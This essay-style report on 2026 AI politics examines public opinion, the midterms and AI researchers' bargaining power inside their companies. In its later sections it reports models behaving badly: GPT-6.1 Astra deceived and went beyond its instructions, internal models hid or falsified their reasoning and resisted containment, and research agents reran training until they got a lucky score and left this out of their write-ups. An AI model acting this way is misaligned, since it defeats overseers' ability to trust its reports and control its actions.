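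By late 2026 most Americans agreed with the researchers that AI was developing too fast. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64 percent of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Pollsters asked different questions in earlier years, so these figures can't show how much opinion had changed.

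People can also agree with a pollster about an issue without basing their vote on it. In the November midterm elections, candidates of both parties talked about lost jobs, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. These worries came largely from voters' own lives, and few were among the dangers that Bengio or "Pacing the Frontier" had emphasised.

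Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups backed by the AI industry did poorly, however, and those favouring safety rules did well. Transformer thought strong legislation had become much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it. If Congress acts, researchers may get rules they have wanted since 2023 as a result of voters' anger about other issues.

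### An audience or a competing interest

Policymakers seem to have listened to AI researchers more after ChatGPT was released. In 2017, more than a thousand researchers endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles. California's legislature supported the principles in a non-binding resolution, but little else happened. After ChatGPT's release, the Senate held its first hearing within six months. By mid-2026, CeSIA's head counted 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023.

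Part of that change happened because models became more capable. Mythos alarmed the White House before Anthropic had released it, so officials were reacting to what the model could do rather than to how widely it was used. ChatGPT may have made them more willing to believe the warning, but such a demonstration would probably have worried a government at any time.

Deployment also created interests opposed to strict limits on AI. Axios estimated that companies tied to AI made up about 40 percent of the American stock market's value. The administration's website for *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes a race for "global dominance". These interests help explain why governments accepted published safety plans and voluntary tests but refused a pause, which would have cost companies and their investors far more. They can't fully explain the refusal, because the Senate had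 dismissed a pause in 2023, when much less money was at stake.

The June export controls are hard to explain as a simple contest between expert advice and commercial interest. The administration made one of the world's most valuable start-ups withdraw its best product while promising not to stifle AI. It acted on a technical report about a threat to national security, an issue it already cared about. For three years, researchers had been asking for a government able to stop a dangerous model. When officials stopped one, they relied on secret evidence that the company's own researchers thought was weak and used a power that no legislature had designed for the purpose.

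## AI researchers' bargaining power inside their companies

Governments have mostly left AI companies to decide which models to train, when to release them and which customers to accept. Staff have sometimes changed these decisions. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees got their dismissed chief executive reinstated in less than a week. Staff have had less success in getting companies to accept restraint that would hurt their business, and AI that can do their research could reduce the leverage they still have.

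### The case for strong leverage

A Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist argues that AI companies have much more to fear from losing staff than other technology companies do. It reports an AI expert's earlier estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a leading model. That number has grown, but the work often requires doctoral-level training, so companies can't quickly train replacements. The commentary puts the pay of outstanding researchers at $5 million a year or more. In 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He may have exaggerated, but companies don't offer anything close to that for people they can easily replace.

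Researchers who dislike a decision can leave easily, because rivals want to hire them and investors will fund their start-ups. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. AI companies also still need researchers after releasing a leading model, because it soon falls behind.

One AI investor writes that AI researchers may be "the most powerful workforce in modern history". The description is flattering, and investors have good reason to stay on friendly terms with people who may found the next start-up, but they also see what companies pay to keep their staff. The investor admits that staff power has limits. Executives control training budgets that can reach billions of dollars, and companies replace those who resign, often with people who have similar ideas. Perhaps no single employee could stop a release.

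Staff at AI companies may care more about AI's risks than their bosses do, but this is doubtful because many own shares in their company, so they also lose money if it grows more slowly.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. More than 4,000 signed a letter asking Google to cancel its contract and promise never to build warfare technology, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would let the contract expire the following year. It also published AI principles and, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, said it would not develop technology designed to cause harm or to enable surveillance that violated international norms.

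The employees almost certainly changed Google's decision about Maven. Managers had hoped the project would lead to larger military contracts, and no comparably powerful group was pressing them to withdraw. But the concession cost Google little, since the contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first and its parent company had revenue of more than $130 billion that year.

The restriction that Google's staff won applied only to their own company. The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors, and Google kept working with the armed forces on other projects. In February 2025, less than seven years after making the promise about weapons and surveillance, Google removed it from its principles.

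### The threat to leave OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors brought him back and resigned. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, had promised them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

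Investors as well as employees wanted OpenAI to reinstate Sam Altman in November 2023, but the investors had no power to remove the directors. The board could have defied them, but it could not have run a research company if the researchers had quit. Altman's return is therefore the best evidence that AI staff can force a decision on the people formally in charge.

OpenAI's staff used their bargaining power in favour of commercial growth. The board's duty was to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, even at investors' expense, and the staff drove out directors who had been willing to defy investors. The directors did not say they had dismissed Altman over a safety dispute, so the staff were not rejecting a particular safety measure. Many employees also had money at stake, because Altman's dismissal put in doubt a planned share sale that would have valued the company at about $86 billion.

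Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team working on how to control future superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team. These researchers had much less bargaining power than the staff as a whole because the company could keep releasing products without them, but not without nearly all its employees.

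### The right to warn

In May 2024, journalists revealed that people leaving OpenAI could lose their shares if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised and dropped the practice. In June, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".

The signers asked companies not to punish people for criticism about risks. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. If that failed, they wanted employees to be free to publish confidential information about dangers.

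California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It does not give staff a general right to share confidential evidence with the press. In 2026 the think tank IFP was still urging Congress to pass whistleblower protections for AI company employees.

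The letter probably helped, but it wasn't the only cause. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, had included similar protections, and his expert advisers later recommended them. The protections also place little burden on a company unless it has something to hide. They still help employees who can't stop a project, because those employees can tell a regulator about it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

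Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon stopped using Claude and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Hours later, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks.

Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees signed the letter "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their companies to resist pressure from officials. The employees wrote that the officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear "that the other will give in", and that this strategy would work only if nobody knew where the others stood.

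The letter did not prevent OpenAI's deal. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think the agreement allows a broad range of military uses, including surveillance of US citizens. The signers may have strengthened the position of colleagues who wanted limits, but neither Axios nor TechRadar reports a concession to them.

Google's staff only had to persuade one company to give up a small contract in 2018, whereas in 2026 the Pentagon found another supplier within hours and had shown that it would punish a company for refusing. The signers of the 2026 letter also put less pressure on their employers than OpenAI's staff did in 2023, when almost everyone at the company threatened to leave and had a job waiting elsewhere.

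### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI became more cautious in the summer of 2026. Altman said the July attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause its own model training, Axios reported. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Altman presented this as company policy, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). On 1 September, the company announced that it would soon release Astra widely but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

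On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception. Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) that the model would also go beyond its instructions without checking back.

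The public accounts do not show who made the decision. Researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes a formal procedure for dangerous capabilities, in which a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. But Jain's reasons were about the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities, so OpenAI may have used a different procedure.

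The researchers' findings probably caused the cancellation, since OpenAI had planned the launch before it had the results. That doesn't show the researchers could have stopped a model their executives wanted to release. OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution, because customers don't want software that deceives them and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The delay was also short. Mowshowitz's newsletter reported that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

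### Doubts about stronger models

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. The models had been hard to contain in tests, and the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

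Several employees told Mills that executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were, and sources feared the executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost and had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. The sources were anonymous, and "many" could mean anything from a tenth of the staff to most of it.

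Some researchers have resigned in protest. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that an OpenAI researcher left over ethical concerns in February 2026, the same week that an Anthropic researcher announced he was leaving, partly to write poetry. Fortune (2026) reported that another Anthropic researcher resigned in September and warned that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said that nobody had a reliable way to make AI systems pursue the right goals.

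If he is right about senior staff, the most worried people are also among the hardest to replace, so they should have the most leverage. He suggested that they don't use it because commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors keep companies building. An employee who shares that fear may think a strike would only help a worse company take the lead. "Pacing the Frontier" asked for international tools to slow AI development for much the same reason. Mills describes arguments and fears among the staff, but no organised threat to stop work.

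### Can AI do the researchers' work?

AI companies already rely on their own models for much technical work. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, Axios reported. Anthropic also says that humans make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of the work, according to The Decoder. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks, according to *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* in The Information.

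These claims come from companies that sell the models. The share of code that models write is also a poor measure of how much research AI can do, since a researcher may spend a week deciding which experiment to run and then let a model write all the code for it.

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether AI could do original research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

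The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with only a little logistical help. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the research was poor, and the researchers who ran the test rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing course. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

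The graders knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approaches. With only two papers, the experiment also can't show how often agents would succeed. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in similar ways.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a narrower test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a way of improving a model after its initial training. Epoch compared their results with a recent method developed by human researchers, which neither had seen and in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable's method brought no real improvement.

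Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and Sol's left it out. Researchers had to check every result themselves, so such an agent saves less labour. The training data of two newer models probably included the human method, but they did not match it.

Other evidence suggests that AI research could be automated sooner. IFP cites an Anthropic experiment on an AI safety problem in which models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers given similar time. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents do best when they can work towards a fixed score, and that much research has no such score. IFP also cites a forecast by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. The forecast is highly uncertain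 because it extends recent trends with a simple model.

### When automation weakens a strike

AI that helps researchers doesn't necessarily reduce their leverage. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants tried to make a training program run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6, which made them about 1.8 times as fast. But the task still took a person 4.4 hours. If every researcher at a company became 1.8 times as productive and half of them stopped work, the company would still lose half its research, which would be a larger amount than before the speedup.

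Researchers lose bargaining power when AI models can do most of their work. Suppose a company employs 100 researchers, and its models learn to do everything except choose projects and check results, which ten people can manage. If the other 90 walk out, the company can keep going. In 2023, more than 90 percent of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, but even a threat that large might not be enough at a company that needs only ten of its researchers. Managers could also fill those ten positions with the people least likely to join a strike.

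The 90 who left might still know more than anyone else about whether the models were safe, but the company would lose little if they stopped work. A safety researcher who refuses to test a model may even help managers release it sooner, unless a law or an important customer requires the test. Without such a requirement, the researcher's leverage would come mainly from telling what they know to regulators, courts and journalists who want to hear it.

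The 2026 experiments suggest that researchers who choose good questions and recognise bad results are still hard to replace. Staff who mainly write code and run experiments are probably losing leverage already. Their loss of leverage could weaken the researchers too, because in 2023 OpenAI's board could not defy the staff when almost all of them acted together.

### Rivals and unreleased models

Even staff who can stop their own company may not be able to stop anyone else. When some physicists refused missile-defence money in the 1980s, other scientists took the contracts. Open-weight models make refusal even less effective, because customers who run a model themselves don't need the developer's staff. American companies and officials also fear that Chinese open-weight models are catching up, according to Axios. But as long as the best models remain private, staff who refuse a customer can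 still deny it the most capable AI.

Companies can also use a model without releasing it. In August 2026 Anthropic said an unreleased "Model 2" was noticeably better than its existing models at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic said it routinely trains experimental versions for its own use.

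Blocking a model's release is a weaker restraint if the company can still use the model internally. The company loses sales and the public doesn't get the model, but the model can still write code and help build its successors. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Staff who persuade their company to keep a dangerous model internal may therefore speed up the automation that threatens their own bargaining power. Mills reports that employees at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

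Academics can test a public AI model and publish what they find, but only people with the company's permission can examine an internal one. Employees may then be the only witnesses to a dangerous test result, as Frances Haugen's colleagues were to Facebook's research on teenagers. Legal protection for whistleblowers therefore becomes more important as the gap between internal and public models grows.

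Companies have begun to let in more outsiders, on terms the companies set. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its public report. In November OpenAI placed assessors from METR and three other organisations inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, its rules for the programme cover discussions with employees, disputes and publication. Amodei's proposed law would make such access compulsory. For now OpenAI can end the programme at any time, including after an assessor finds something its own staff have been worried about.
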